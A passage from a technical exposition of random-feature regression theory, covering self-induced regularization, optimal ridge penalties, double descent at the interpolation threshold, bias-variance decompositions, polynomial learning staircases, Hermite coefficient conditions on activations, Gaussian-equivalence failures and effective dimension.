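
The difference is greatest at n = d, where the risk of least squares diverges but the self-induced penalty of 0.363d keeps the network's risk finite. For the wide network, V peaks at about 0.47 near n/d = 1.4, where least squares has a variance of 2.5 per unit of noise.

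At n/d = 10 the two methods have nearly equal risk, because most of the error in both comes from the unavoidable d/n term. The penalty lowers the variance from 0.056 to 0.051 and adds a bias of 0.0016, so the network's risk is about 5% lower. The approximations V ≈ 0.1 and B ≈ 0.0013 are already fairly accurate here.

If half of the noise in this example came from a nonlinear part of the target instead, with F*² = τ² = 0.25, B and V would stay the same. The risk at n/d = 10 would rise from 0.053 to 0.303 because the nonlinear part adds a floor of 0.25.

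The activation matters most when there are few samples per dimension. The nearly linear function erf(u/√2) gives a penalty of only 0.047d. With the same linear target and noise, its risk at n = d is 1.03, about twice that of ReLU and slightly above the risk of predicting zero. At n/d = 10 its risk is 0.055, between those of ReLU and least squares. The shifted absolute value |u − 0.5| instead gives too strong a penalty, 2.1d, and its risk at n/d = 10 is 0.072.

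### When an explicit penalty helps

These examples suggest that there is a best total penalty, and that some activations supply too little of it and others too much. The best value of κ follows from the earlier result for linear regression, where the best penalty for a β of known length and unknown direction is dτ²/F1². The result carries over because the inputs have no preferred direction, so the limiting risk depends on β only through its length. The nonlinear part of the target counts as extra noise, and the best penalty becomes

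(τ² + F*²)/(F1²/d) = d/ρ.

Comparing d/ρ with dκ shows that the best κ is 1/ρ.

The network alone gives κ = 1/ζ², and a positive λ can only raise κ. Mei and Montanari prove that, as λ increases from zero, the risk either rises throughout or first falls and then rises.

- If ρ ≥ ζ², the self-induced penalty is already at least as large as the best one. Any explicit penalty raises the risk, so λ = 0 is optimal.
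- If ρ < ζ², the self-induced penalty is too small, and the best explicit penalty is λ = (d/n)(μ1²/ρ − μ*²).

The critical signal-to-noise ratio is thus ζ². Mei and Montanari write it as a function ρ* of both ζ and n/d:

ρ* = (q² − q)/((1 − n/d)q + n/d),

where q is the negative solution of q² + (ζ²n/d − ζ² − 1)q − ζ²n/d = 0. Moving terms in this equation gives q² − q = ζ²((1 − n/d)q + n/d). The numerator of ρ* is therefore exactly ζ² times its denominator, so ρ* = ζ² for every n/d.

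Mei and Montanari's preprint is inconsistent about when λ = 0 is optimal. In Proposition 5.2, it is optimal below the critical ratio, but in the discussion and the argument in the proof, it is optimal above that ratio, which agrees with the derivation here. In the journal version's overview, they also describe a vanishing penalty as best when the signal-to-noise ratio is high.

For ReLU the critical ratio is 2.75, so λ = 0 is optimal when the combined variance of noise and nonlinearity is at most 36% of the variance of the linear signal. For erf(u/√2) the limit is about 5%. A nearly linear activation therefore needs an explicit penalty much more often.

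The worked example has ρ = 2, just below the critical ratio for ReLU, so a small penalty helps. The best λ is 0.034 at n/d = 1, which lowers the risk from 0.508 to 0.500, and 0.0034 at n/d = 10, which lowers it from 0.0526 to 0.0523. The risk for a linear target at the best λ is F1²(1 − s).

With much more noise, the penalty greatly reduces the risk. Mei and Montanari plot the risk against λ for ρ = 5 and ρ = 1/10, both at n/d = 10. At ρ = 5, the curve for the widest networks is lowest as λ tends to zero. At ρ = 1/10, with F1² = 1, the formula gives a risk of 1.02 at λ = 0, slightly worse than predicting zero, and 0.51 at the best penalty, λ = 0.24. The reduction is larger with fewer samples. At n/d = 1.4, the best penalty lowers the risk from 4.8 at λ = 0 to 0.89.

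A nonlinear target can be a reason to add a penalty even when its labels are exact. The second and third targets in Mei and Montanari's test have exact labels, but their nonlinear parts reduce ρ to 2. A wide ReLU network should therefore have a small positive λ for them, as it should for a linear target with noise variance 0.5.

Above the critical ratio, λ = 0 is the best available choice, but the network is still regularized too strongly. The extreme case is a linear target with exact labels, for which ρ is infinite and the best κ is zero. Least squares on the inputs then recovers the target perfectly once n reaches d, while the wide ReLU network still has a risk of 0.0016·F1² when n = 10d.

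A comparison of the next terms in the expansion shows where least squares becomes better. For large n/d and λ = 0, the risk of the network minus that of least squares is approximately

(κ²F1² − 2κτ²)(d/n)²

for a linear target. This is negative when κ < 2/ρ, or equivalently when ρ < 2ζ². A wide ridgeless ReLU network therefore has the lower risk up to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.5. At ρ = 5 and n/d = 10, the risks are 0.0220 for the network and 0.0222 for least squares, in units of F1². At ρ = 6 they are 0.0186 and 0.0185.

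An explicit penalty can correct an activation that is too close to linear, but not one that is too nonlinear. With the best λ, all activations with ζ² ≥ ρ reach the same risk in the wide limit, because λ can bring each of them to κ = 1/ρ. At ρ = 2, these include ReLU and erf(u/√2). The activation |u − 0.5| cannot match them at this ratio, because its own penalty is already about four times the best one.

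## Width, the peak at interpolation and regularization

The d/n law describes networks with far more neurons than samples. At smaller widths, the number of fitted weights also matters. For a ReLU network with ten samples per dimension (n = 10d) and no ridge penalty, the variance factor V is about 0.10 when the network is very wide, but 1 at width N = 5d, because the fit then estimates 5d output weights instead of d linear coefficients. The risk diverges as N approaches n and falls again beyond that point, a pattern known as double descent.

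### The ridgeless risk at finite width

Mei and Montanari give the limit λ → 0 in their Theorem 3 as ratios of long polynomials. The polynomials simplify when written in terms of s, the factor by which the fit shrinks the linear coefficients. Let m be the smaller of n/d and N/d. Then

s = ½[1 + 1/ζ² + m − √((1 + 1/ζ² + m)² − 4m)],

which is the equation for a very wide network with m in place of n/d. With fewer neurons than samples (N < n),

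B = (1 − s)·n/(n − N) and V = N/(n − N).

With more neurons than samples (N > n),

B = B∞ + (1 − s)·n/(N − n) and V = V∞ + n/(N − n),

where B∞ and V∞ are the values for a very wide network at the same n/d.

When N < n, Ba and colleagues proved that the variance factor is V, which depends on neither d nor the activation. When N > n, their theorem gives the variance only through a pair of implicit equations, but their Corollary 5 shows that it tends to n/(N − n) when d is much larger than n. The formula here has the same limit because V∞ vanishes there.

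The next table uses n = 10d, ReLU and a linear target with F1² = 1 and τ² = 0.5. The last column gives the risk at the best penalty for each width.

| N/d | N/n | B | V | Risk, λ = 0 | Risk, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.111 | 0.553 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.163 | 1 | 0.663 | 0.179 |
| 10 | 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.125 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.040 | 1.10 | 0.591 | 0.095 |
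| 100 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.213 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| very large | very large | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.053 | 0.052 |

Below the threshold, the ridgeless risk is lowest near N = 2.4d, where it is 0.40. Beyond the threshold, the risk falls below that value only if the network has more than about 2.5 neurons per sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better.

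The d/n law holds only when the network is much wider still. Finite width adds n/(N − n) to the variance factor V, while the d linear coefficients add about d/n. The two terms are equal when N = n + n²/d, which is 30,000 neurons for d = 1,000 and n = 5,000. With 10,000 neurons, V = 1.20, of which 1 comes from finite width and only 0.20 from the input dimension.

### Why the risk diverges at N = n

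As in least squares on the raw inputs, the fit amplifies noise in directions where the training data barely vary. Here these are the directions in which the feature matrix Φ has small singular values, and the noise produces large output weights along them. These weights affect predictions on new inputs because the nonlinear part of the activation gives the features some variance in every direction.

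Gaussian equivalence gives a rough estimate of the smallest singular values. If the nonlinear remainders were independent Gaussian noise and the linear part were absent, the smallest sample variance of the features would be (1 − √(N/n))² times the true variance. This factor is 0.086 at N = n/2, 0.003 at N = 0.9n and zero at N = n. Beyond N = n, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue grows again because the network has more features to match each label with.

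Mei and Montanari measured the size of the output weights in simulations with d = 100, n = 300, τ² = 0.5 and λ = 10⁻³. As the number of neurons N increased, the training error fell steadily, while the penalty term, proportional to N‖â‖², rose until N = n and then fell towards a constant. By this measure, networks with more than n neurons become simpler as they gain neurons.

In linear regression on the raw inputs, only the variance diverges at the interpolation threshold. In a random-feature network the bias diverges too, even for a linear target with exact labels. Below the threshold, the full risk can be rearranged as

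F1²(1 − s) + F*² + [F1²(1 − s) + F*² + τ²]·N/(n − N).

This has the same form as the risk of a regression that leaves out relevant inputs. The best combination of N random features misses a fraction 1 − s of the linear signal, and the missed part acts as label noise in the fit. Beyond the threshold, finite width adds the same bracket, multiplied by n/(N − n), to the risk. At N = n = 3d, for example, a noise-free linear target causes the same divergence as pure label noise of variance 0.145F1².

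Mei and Montanari ran simulations with this kind of target and three samples per dimension, setting F1² = 1 and τ² = 0, so all of the error was bias. They tried λ = 10⁻⁸, as a numerically stable stand-in for zero, and λ = 10⁻³, and the simulations matched the formula for both. At N = n, the formula gives a risk of about 150 for the smaller penalty and 0.58 for the larger one. With the larger penalty, the risk has only a slight peak, reaching about 0.63 near N = 2.5d.

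### More samples at a fixed width

The peak also appears when N stays fixed and the number of samples n grows. With N = 10d and the same target and noise as in the table, the ridgeless risk rises as samples are added, from 0.47 at n = 3d to 0.69 at n = 5d, and diverges at n = 10d. It then falls to 0.58 at n = 20d and 0.10 at n = 100d. Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain that, in general, the risk stays close to that of kernel ridge regression while n is much smaller than N, peaks at n = N, and then settles at the approximation error of the N features.

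Mei and Montanari's Theorem 5 gives this final level. For a ridgeless network it reduces to F1²(1 − s) + F*², with s evaluated at m = N/d. Noise no longer affects the error, but width still limits it. A ReLU network with N = 5d fails to capture 8.2% of the linear signal's variance, however many samples it is trained on. The missed fraction falls to 3.9% at N = 10d and 0.4% at N = 100d. For large N/d, it is about d/(ζ²N).

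A network with fewer neurons than samples thus faces a trade-off. When N is much larger than d and much smaller than n, its risk is approximately

F*² + F1²·d/(ζ²N) + (τ² + F*²)·N/n.

The best width is N = √(ρnd)/ζ, and the risk above F*² is then

2√(F1²(τ² + F*²)·d/(ζ²n)).

Without a penalty, the risk of even the best network in this range falls only as √(d/n), the rate that Barron's bound gives after balancing similar terms. With 1,000 samples per dimension and ρ = 2, the best width is about 27d and gives a risk of 0.028, compared with 0.0005 for a very wide network.

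The test error can also peak at n = d, more gently than at n = N. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) distinguishes the two peaks by examining the eigenvalues of the feature covariance. In tanh networks with N = 10d, the spectrum splits once n exceeds d, with d large eigenvalues coming from the activation's linear part and N − d small ones from the nonlinear part. The smallest eigenvalue of the whole spectrum reaches zero only at n = N. At n = d the linear part alone would have eigenvalues near zero, but the nonlinear part raises them, an effect called self-induced regularization.

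In the formula for V, the peak at n = N comes from n/(N − n), and the peak near n = d comes from V∞. At n = d, V∞ is 0.44 for ReLU but 1.84 for the nearly linear activation erf(u/√2). d'Ascoli and colleagues likewise found that the peak near n = d stands out only for noisy labels and nearly linear activations. It disappears without label noise, whereas the peak at n = N remains. Explicit penalties strongly reduced the peak at n = N but had little effect on the peak near n = d.

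### Three ratios with different effects

| Ratio | What it controls | Term in the ridgeless risk |
|---|---|---|
| N/n, neurons per sample | the position of the peak and the extra variance from finite width | N/(n − N) below the peak, n/(N − n) above it |
| d/n, dimension-to-sample ratio | the noise cost that remains in a very wide network | V∞, about d/n when n is much larger than d |
| N/d, neurons per input dimension | the linear signal that the features miss with unlimited data | 1 − s, about d/(ζ²N) when N is much larger than d |

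The ratios are easy to confuse because linear regression on the raw inputs has d parameters, so the two possible positions of the peak coincide. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) also distinguishes the input-dimension peak, the feature-count peak and other peaks that come from the structure of the data in its survey of earlier work.

Doubling n at constant N and d leaves N/d unchanged but halves both N/n and d/n. This reduces the unavoidable error from noise but may also move the network to the peak in test error at interpolation. Doubling d, n and N together leaves the limiting risk unchanged.

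### Which source of randomness causes the peak

The bias used so far averages only over the label noise. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, average over the inputs, the first-layer weights and the label noise before they compute the bias. By symmetry, the average prediction for a linear target β·x is a multiple of the target, sβ·x, apart from a constant, and the bias becomes F1²(1 − s)². This bias never increases with width and stays finite at N = n. For ReLU with n = 10d, it falls to 0.0015F1² at the threshold and stays there at all larger widths.

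The divergence therefore comes entirely from the variance. Adlam and Pennington split the variance into one term for each source of randomness and one for each combination of sources. The term for the weights alone measures how much the prediction varies with the weights after averaging over the data. An interaction term measures the variation that two or three sources produce together, beyond what they produce separately. Two terms diverge at N = n: the interaction of weights and inputs, and the interaction of weights, inputs and label noise. Because the first does not involve label noise, the peak occurs even without noise, though noise makes it higher.

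Simpler decompositions have led to opposite conclusions because they assign the interaction between the weights and the data to different sources. Averaging over the weights first counts it as "variance due to optimization", while averaging over the data first counts it as "variance due to sampling". Both labels are misleading, since averaging over either the weights or the data is enough to remove the divergence.

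d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, use a fixed order instead: noise first, then first-layer weights, then inputs. In their decomposition the noise and initialization variances diverge, while the sampling variance and the bias stay finite and are constant beyond N = n. The two accounts agree, because this initialization variance includes the interaction of weights and inputs. Their calculation relies on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but it matched simulations at d = 200. The disagreement in the literature is thus largely about definitions, a problem that *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features* (2022) also raises for networks with a linear activation.

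The decomposition predicts the effect of averaging the predictions of K networks trained on the same data with independent first layers. For N > n and no penalty, the formula of d'Ascoli and colleagues implies that averaging divides the extra risk from finite width by K. A single network with KN neurons does slightly better, since n/(KN − n) is smaller than n/(K(N − n)). For N < n, averaging can do better than widening. For example, at N = n/2, doubling the width moves the network to the peak, which averaging two networks avoids.

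Averaging over independent training sets also removes the peak. Adlam and Pennington find that this uses computation more efficiently than averaging over first layers when the network is wide, but less efficiently when it is narrow. However, they compare the two methods by number of fits, and each additional training set also requires new data.

### Is the peak an artefact of missing regularization?

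One can object that nobody needs to fit an ill-conditioned regression without a penalty. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, observe that the peak appears mostly in models with no regularization or too little. For linear regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs, they prove that ridge regression with the best penalty never gets worse as n grows. The best penalty is dτ²/F1² for every n, and the risk is then the average of

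Σᵢ τ²/(γᵢ² + dτ²/F1²),

where γ₁, …, γ_d are the singular values of the input matrix. Adding a sample cannot reduce any singular value, so it cannot increase the sum. The penalty also keeps each denominator away from zero, which removes the cause of the divergence. A similar proof covers models of growing size that see the inputs through a random projection.

Mei and Montanari evaluated their formula for random features at n = 10d and ρ = 5, choosing the best λ at each width. The peak vanished, and the risk fell steadily as N grew. Nakkiran and colleagues ran two experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with 784 pixels each. They varied the sample size with 500 random ReLU features, then varied the number of features with 500 samples. In both experiments, the peak appeared when the penalty was weak and disappeared when it was optimal.

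The objection is therefore right about the peak, but width still matters with a tuned penalty. In the table above, the best penalty lowers the risk at N = 5d from 0.663 to 0.179, which is still more than three times the risk of a very wide network. The best λ also changes with the width, from about 0.038 at N = 5d to 0.0034 for a very wide network, so a single value chosen in advance will suit some widths poorly.

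Even with a tuned penalty, more samples can increase the expected test error for some data distributions. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a two-dimensional example in which one rare input direction has very noisy labels and the other has exact labels. The same penalty applies to both directions, and the expected test error at the best penalty rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one sample to above 8.179 with two.

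*Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) argues that Bayesian estimators can also have a double-descent peak and illustrates it with polynomial regression. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (2026) allows for misspecified models in ridge-penalized random-feature regression. Its bounds on the predictive variance are rescaled versions of the usual variance, so any peak stays at the same width.

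*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) proves that with a tuned penalty, more random features do not increase the test error, so infinite width is at least as good as any finite width. It also shows that for a large class of tasks in which the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients follow power laws, near-optimal performance requires a training error much smaller than the test error. On these tasks, a penalty large enough to prevent a close fit to the training data would raise the test error.

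## Sample sizes that grow as a power of the dimension

In the proportional regime, the risk of a wide network never falls below F*², the variance of the target's nonlinear part. With far more samples, the network learns nonlinear functions one polynomial degree at a time. It learns the quadratic part once n is well above d²/2 and the cubic part once n is well above d³/6. Between these thresholds, the risk hardly changes, so its graph against log n / log d looks like a staircase.

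### One degree at a time

Any function on the sphere with finite variance is a sum of polynomial parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, each uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. In high dimension, for example, x₁³ is the sum of a cubic part, x₁³ − 3x₁, and a linear part, 3x₁. Let F_ℓ² be the variance of the target's degree-ℓ part.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that kernel ridge regression recovers only the parts of the target function of degree at most ℓ when n is much larger than d^ℓ log d and smaller than d^(ℓ+1) by a factor of at least a small power of d. The risk then tends to F²_(ℓ+1) + F²_(ℓ+2) + …, and label noise no longer contributes. The same holds for a random-feature network with unlimited samples, with its width N in place of n.

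No other kernel method whose kernel depends only on the angle between inputs does better. The lower bound holds for any loss function, even when the coefficients are chosen with full knowledge of the target. It also applies to the kernels that describe deep, fully connected networks in lazy training. None of these methods can beat a constant prediction on the target x₁³ − 3x₁ with noticeably fewer than d³ samples, although a network that trains its first layer can learn some targets of this kind with far fewer.

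The limit on samples follows from the limit on neurons. A kernel method predicts with a sum Σⱼ cⱼ h(x·xⱼ/d) over the n training inputs, where h is the kernel as a function of x·xⱼ/d. This sum is a random-feature network with n neurons, activation h (up to scaling) and the training inputs as its random weight vectors. A kernel method trained on n samples therefore cannot learn a function that N = n random neurons cannot approximate.

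Classical nonparametric theory guarantees a small error only when n is exponential in d, so it gives little guidance when n grows as a power of d. Ghorbani and colleagues consider d ≥ 100 and n between 10⁴ and 10⁸ typical of modern machine learning. At d = 100, this range of n is d² to d⁴.

### Counting coefficients

A general polynomial in d variables has about d^ℓ/ℓ! coefficients of degree ℓ. For d = 100, there are exactly 100 linear, 5,050 quadratic and 171,700 cubic coefficients. The sphere has slightly fewer independent functions, 5,049 quadratic and 171,600 cubic, because x₁² + … + x_d² is constant there.

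The ratio that matters for degree ℓ is therefore coefficients per sample, d^ℓ/(ℓ! n). The dimension-to-sample ratio d/n is the case ℓ = 1.

| n, for d = 100 | log n / log d | Linear coefficients per sample, d/n | Quadratic coefficients per sample | Cubic coefficients per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 172 |
| 5,050 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1 | 34 |
| 30,000 | 2.24 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 5.7 |
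| 1,000,000 | 3.00 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.17 |

At realistic sizes, the factor ℓ! moves the steps of the staircase to the left of the whole-number values of log n / log d where drawings usually place them. At d = 100, the number of samples equals the number of quadratic coefficients when log n / log d is 1.85, and the number of cubic coefficients when it is 2.62.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072, and a general quadratic function of it has about 4.7 million coefficients. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of this size, or about 16 per dimension but only about 0.01 per quadratic coefficient. If the pixels were uncorrelated and had equal variance, a kernel method would learn little beyond a linear function from these images.

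The kernel's eigenvalues explain why low degrees come first. In the kernel of an infinitely wide network, degree k has total weight c_k², the square of the activation's Hermite coefficient, spread equally over about d^k/k! independent polynomials. Each of them has an eigenvalue e of about k!·c_k²/d^k. Ridge regression multiplies the corresponding coefficient of the target by roughly

ne/(ne + λ + c₊²),

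where c₊² is the combined weight of the degrees that are still too high to learn. This factor is near 1 when n is much larger than d^k/k! and near 0 when n is much smaller. The term c₊² is the self-induced regularization from the proportional regime, except that it now comes only from the higher degrees.

### Spectral conditions beyond the sphere

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, replace the assumption that the data lie on a sphere with three main conditions on the kernel.

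- Hypercontractivity: for functions built from the leading eigenfunctions, high moments are at most a constant times the matching power of the variance. This rules out eigenfunctions that are concentrated on a few rare inputs, which a sample could miss.
- Nearly constant diagonal: after removal of the leading eigenfunctions, the kernel value K(x, x) is about the same at every training input. The discarded part then acts like an equal ridge penalty on every sample. A matching condition applies to the random weights.
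- Spectral gap: let e₁ ≥ e₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues and T the sum of all those after the m-th. Then n must be far above T/e_m and far below T/e_(m+1).

For a ReLU network with inputs on the sphere and d = 100, when m counts the constant and linear functions, the gap condition requires n to be much larger than 36 and much smaller than about 5,700. Inputs whose coordinates are independent random signs also satisfy the conditions.

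Under these conditions, the smaller of n and N determines the risk. If N is much larger than n, the network recovers the target's projection onto the first m eigenfunctions, as kernel ridge regression does. If n is much larger than N, the same holds with N replacing n in the gap condition. This confirms a conjecture of Ghorbani and colleagues. The result holds for every fixed target and for all penalties from zero up to some threshold, so a network that fits noisy labels exactly can still be optimal among kernel methods. For infinite width, Mei and colleagues drop the gap condition and show that kernel ridge regression behaves like the same method with unlimited data and a larger penalty.

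### The exact risk at each step

The staircase theorems leave out the steps themselves and the case where n and N are of the same order. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, fill both gaps for inputs on the sphere. Suppose n and N grow as any fixed positive powers of d, and let ℓ be the smaller exponent, rounded up to a whole number. The network has already learned all degrees below ℓ, and the risk tends to

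F_ℓ²·B + (τ² + F₊²)·V + F₊²,

where F₊² is the variance of the target's parts of degree above ℓ. At a step, B and V are the same functions as in the proportional regime. It is enough to replace d with d^ℓ/ℓ! and ζ² with ζ_ℓ² = c_ℓ²/c₊², where c₊² now sums the squared coefficients above degree ℓ. (An example in the paper divides by ℓ! where its own definition multiplies.)

For a very wide ridgeless network with many samples per coefficient, the risk is therefore approximately

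F₊² + (τ² + F₊²)·d^ℓ/(ℓ! n) + F_ℓ²·(d^ℓ/(ℓ! n))²/ζ_ℓ⁴.

The d/n law holds at every degree, with the number of coefficients per sample replacing d/n. As before, the parts of the target that the network cannot yet learn act as label noise.

For ReLU at the quadratic step, ζ₂² is 1/(π − 3), or about 7.06. The next table gives the limiting values for a very wide ridgeless network and a purely quadratic target with F₂² = 1.

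| Samples per quadratic coefficient, 2n/d² | n at d = 100 | B | V | Risk, τ² = 0.5 | Risk, τ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.805 | 0.171 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.185 | 0.898 | 0.63 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.649 | 0.35 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 0.0003 | 0.107 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

With moderate noise, the risk falls throughout the step. With τ² = 2, it first rises to about twice the risk of predicting zero, so more data makes the fit worse until n passes roughly d²/2. Similar peaks can appear at every n = d^ℓ/ℓ!, but only when regularization is weak and there is either noise or a target with unlearned higher degrees. ReLU is more prone to them at the quadratic step, where its factor V peaks at 0.92, than at the linear step, where V peaks at 0.47. This is because the degrees above 2 have little weight and provide less self-induced regularization.

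The staircase has flat stretches between its steps only when the dimension is large, and the first row shows how rough it is at d = 100. With ten samples per dimension, the network learns none of the quadratic part under the proportional formula, whereas the formula for the quadratic step gives a noise-free error of 80% of that part's variance. At d = 3,072, with the same ten samples per dimension, that error would be 99% of the variance.

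The theorem treats λ the same way as Mei and Montanari's theorem and assumes that the target's coefficients of degree ℓ and above are independent and random. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for every fixed target. Their simulations use polynomials of a single projection β·x, which do not satisfy the theorem's assumption.

### Width and the peak at N = n

When n and N grow as different powers of d, the formulas agree with the rule that the smaller of the two determines the test error. Hu and colleagues summarize this as a heuristic in which the test error is about the larger of two errors, one with n samples and infinite width and the other with width N and unlimited data.

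When n and N grow as the same power, the peak at N = n returns. The formulas are simplest between two steps, for example when both are of order d^1.5. Let U² be the variance of all the parts that the network has not learned. As λ tends to zero, the risk becomes

- U² + (U² + τ²)·N/(n − N) for N < n,
- U² + (U² + τ²)·n/(N − n) for N > n.

Neither d nor the activation appears in this formula. A network with twice as many neurons as samples has a risk of 2U² + τ², at least double that of a very wide network. With 11 neurons per sample, the excess over the very wide network's risk falls to a tenth of U² + τ². If N/n grows without limit, the risk reaches that of kernel ridge regression, and making N grow as a higher power of d does not lower it further.

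This is many more neurons than the √n log n features in Rudi and Rosasco's bound, but Hu and colleagues point out that the settings differ. Rudi and Rosasco fix the dimension, restrict the target to functions with a finite kernel norm, and compare rates of convergence up to constants. The high-dimensional theory covers targets with an infinite kernel norm and describes risks that need not tend to zero.

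In a simulation with d = 100 and n = 12,500, the test error was lowest for the widest networks, even though their training error was only about 10⁻⁶. But extra width can increase the test error when the penalty is too small. In the example with τ² = 2 and n = d²/2, the very wide ridgeless network has a risk of 1.98. A much narrower network, with N between d and d², cannot learn the quadratic part but doesn't fit the noise either, so its risk is 1. The best penalty lowers the wide network's risk to 0.73, lower than both. Away from the steps and from N = n, no positive penalty improves on the limit λ → 0.

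### Which Hermite coefficients must be nonzero

The lower bounds hold for almost any activation. The network can learn every polynomial of degree up to ℓ only if c₀, c₁, …, c_ℓ are all nonzero, because a zero coefficient removes its degree from the kernel. Hu and colleagues also require at least one nonzero coefficient of degree above ℓ, which supplies the self-induced regularization.

Several standard activations do not satisfy this condition. ReLU satisfies σ(u) − σ(−u) = u, so f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x for every ReLU network of this type, and the network cannot learn a cubic part, however large n and N are. The logistic sigmoid is 1/2 plus an odd function, so a network that uses it cannot learn a quadratic part. Hu and colleagues nevertheless list sigmoid functions among those that satisfy the condition at every degree.

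| Activation | Degrees that the network can learn |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0, 1 and all even degrees |
| tanh | odd degrees |
| Logistic sigmoid | 0 and odd degrees |
| Absolute value | even degrees |
| Shifted ReLU, max(u − 0.5, 0) | all degrees |

(A remark by Ghorbani and colleagues has ReLU's even coefficients vanish, but it is the odd ones from degree 3 on that do.)

Shifting the input to ReLU can make its missing Hermite coefficients nonzero. For max(u − u₀, 0), the coefficient of degree k ≥ 2 is proportional to the Hermite polynomial of degree k − 2 at u₀, so it is zero only if u₀ is a root of that polynomial. A shift of 1 makes the degree-4 coefficient zero, but a shift of 0.5 leaves every coefficient nonzero because the only rational roots of these polynomials are integers.

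The coefficients also determine how sharply each step falls. For the shift of 0.5, ζ_ℓ² is 1.3 at the linear step, 4.6 at the quadratic step and 0.6 at the cubic step. The self-induced penalty is strongest relative to the signal it shrinks at the cubic step, where ζ_ℓ² is smallest.

### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

For ridge regression, Hu and colleagues find that Gaussian equivalence holds at every power of d. With other losses, it can fail once n and N are of order d².

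Wen and colleagues demonstrate this with two targets. The single-index target depends on one projection of the input,

1 + 2h₂(u·x) + h₃(u·x),

where u is a unit vector and h₂ and h₃ are the rescaled Hermite polynomials. The random-polynomial target has the same variance at each degree, but spreads it over all quadratic and cubic polynomials with random coefficients. The Gaussian model therefore makes identical predictions for both. The simulations used ReLU networks with d = 50 and n = 1,250, trained with either the squared loss or the hinge loss. The test measure was either the squared error or the share of wrong signs.

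| Training loss | Test measure | Random-polynomial target | Single-index target |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared | squared | correct | correct |
| squared | wrong signs | correct | wrong |
| hinge | squared | correct | wrong |
| hinge | wrong signs | correct | wrong |

*Is the prediction of the Gaussian model correct?*

The cause already appears in regression on quadratic polynomials alone. A quadratic function with mean zero has the form (x·Bx − tr B)/√2 for a symmetric matrix B. It is a sum of d independent terms, bᵢ(Gᵢ² − 1)/√2, where the bᵢ are the eigenvalues of B and the Gᵢ are the coordinates of x along its eigenvectors, which are standard Gaussians. If B is random, every eigenvalue is small and the sum is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. If the target is h₂(u·x), then B has a single nonzero eigenvalue and the target is (G² − 1)/√2. This has mean zero and variance one, like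 a standard Gaussian, but its fourth moment is 15 instead of 3, and it is positive 32% of the time instead of 50%.

The fitted function is a multiple of the target plus a nearly Gaussian error, so its distribution is non-Gaussian like the target's. With squared losses in training and testing, only means and covariances matter, and the Gaussian model matches those. The fraction of sign errors, however, depends on the whole distribution. A non-quadratic training loss also changes the fitted weights. The problem does not arise when n and N are of order d, because the network then learns none of the quadratic part.

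### The conditional Gaussian repair

Wen and colleagues repair the model by keeping the few directions on which the label depends and making everything else Gaussian. For a single direction u, the feature of neuron j becomes

μ0 + μ1(wⱼ·u)(u·x) + c₂(wⱼ·u)²h₂(u·x) + a Gaussian remainder independent of u·x.

The only non-Gaussian feature is h₂(u·x). With s directions, there are s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian features. This number stays fixed as d grows, while the number of Gaussian features is about d²/2, so the standard tools for Gaussian models still apply. If the label does not depend on any linear projection of the input, as with the random-polynomial target, the repaired model is the same as the original Gaussian one.

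The main theorems state that the repaired model has the same limiting training and test errors as the network. The proof swaps samples one at a time, as at linear scaling, but in two rounds. The first round replaces all parts of degree 3 and above with Gaussian ones, and the second replaces the quadratic parts outside the chosen directions in the same way.

The repair changes predictions about classification. Wen and colleagues measured how often a network could classify all its training examples correctly, with d = 50, n = 1,125 and 60 trials per setting. The boundary between success and failure was close to the repaired model's prediction and differed from the Gaussian model's. For purely random labels, the network can fit every example once it has half as many neurons as samples.

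The theorems cover less than the simulations. They require a smooth convex loss and a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient μ1 shrinks like a small negative power of d. The last condition excludes every fixed activation with a linear part, including ReLU. It is there to control the d very large eigenvalues that the linear part creates in the feature covariance. The experiment with the two targets uses the hinge loss, which is not smooth, so it supports the repair in cases that the proof does not cover. Wen and colleagues leave the explicit error formulas and the extension to higher powers of d to two companion papers, which they listed as in preparation in December 2025.

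## Structured data and the effective dimension

The exact formulas so far assume that the inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all d directions, but real inputs rarely are. In photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a few directions hold much of the variance. If the k-th largest variance is proportional to 1/k, the top 10 of 1,000 directions hold 39% of the total, compared with 1% for isotropic inputs. For such data, d overstates how much the network has to estimate, and a smaller number, the effective dimension, replaces d in the d/n law.

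### Counting the directions that a fit estimates

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, or of the features in a nonlinear model, and let e₁ ≥ e₂ ≥ … be its eigenvalues, the variances along the principal directions. The effective dimension at penalty level λ is

D(λ) = Tr Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹ = e₁/(e₁ + λ) + e₂/(e₂ + λ) + …

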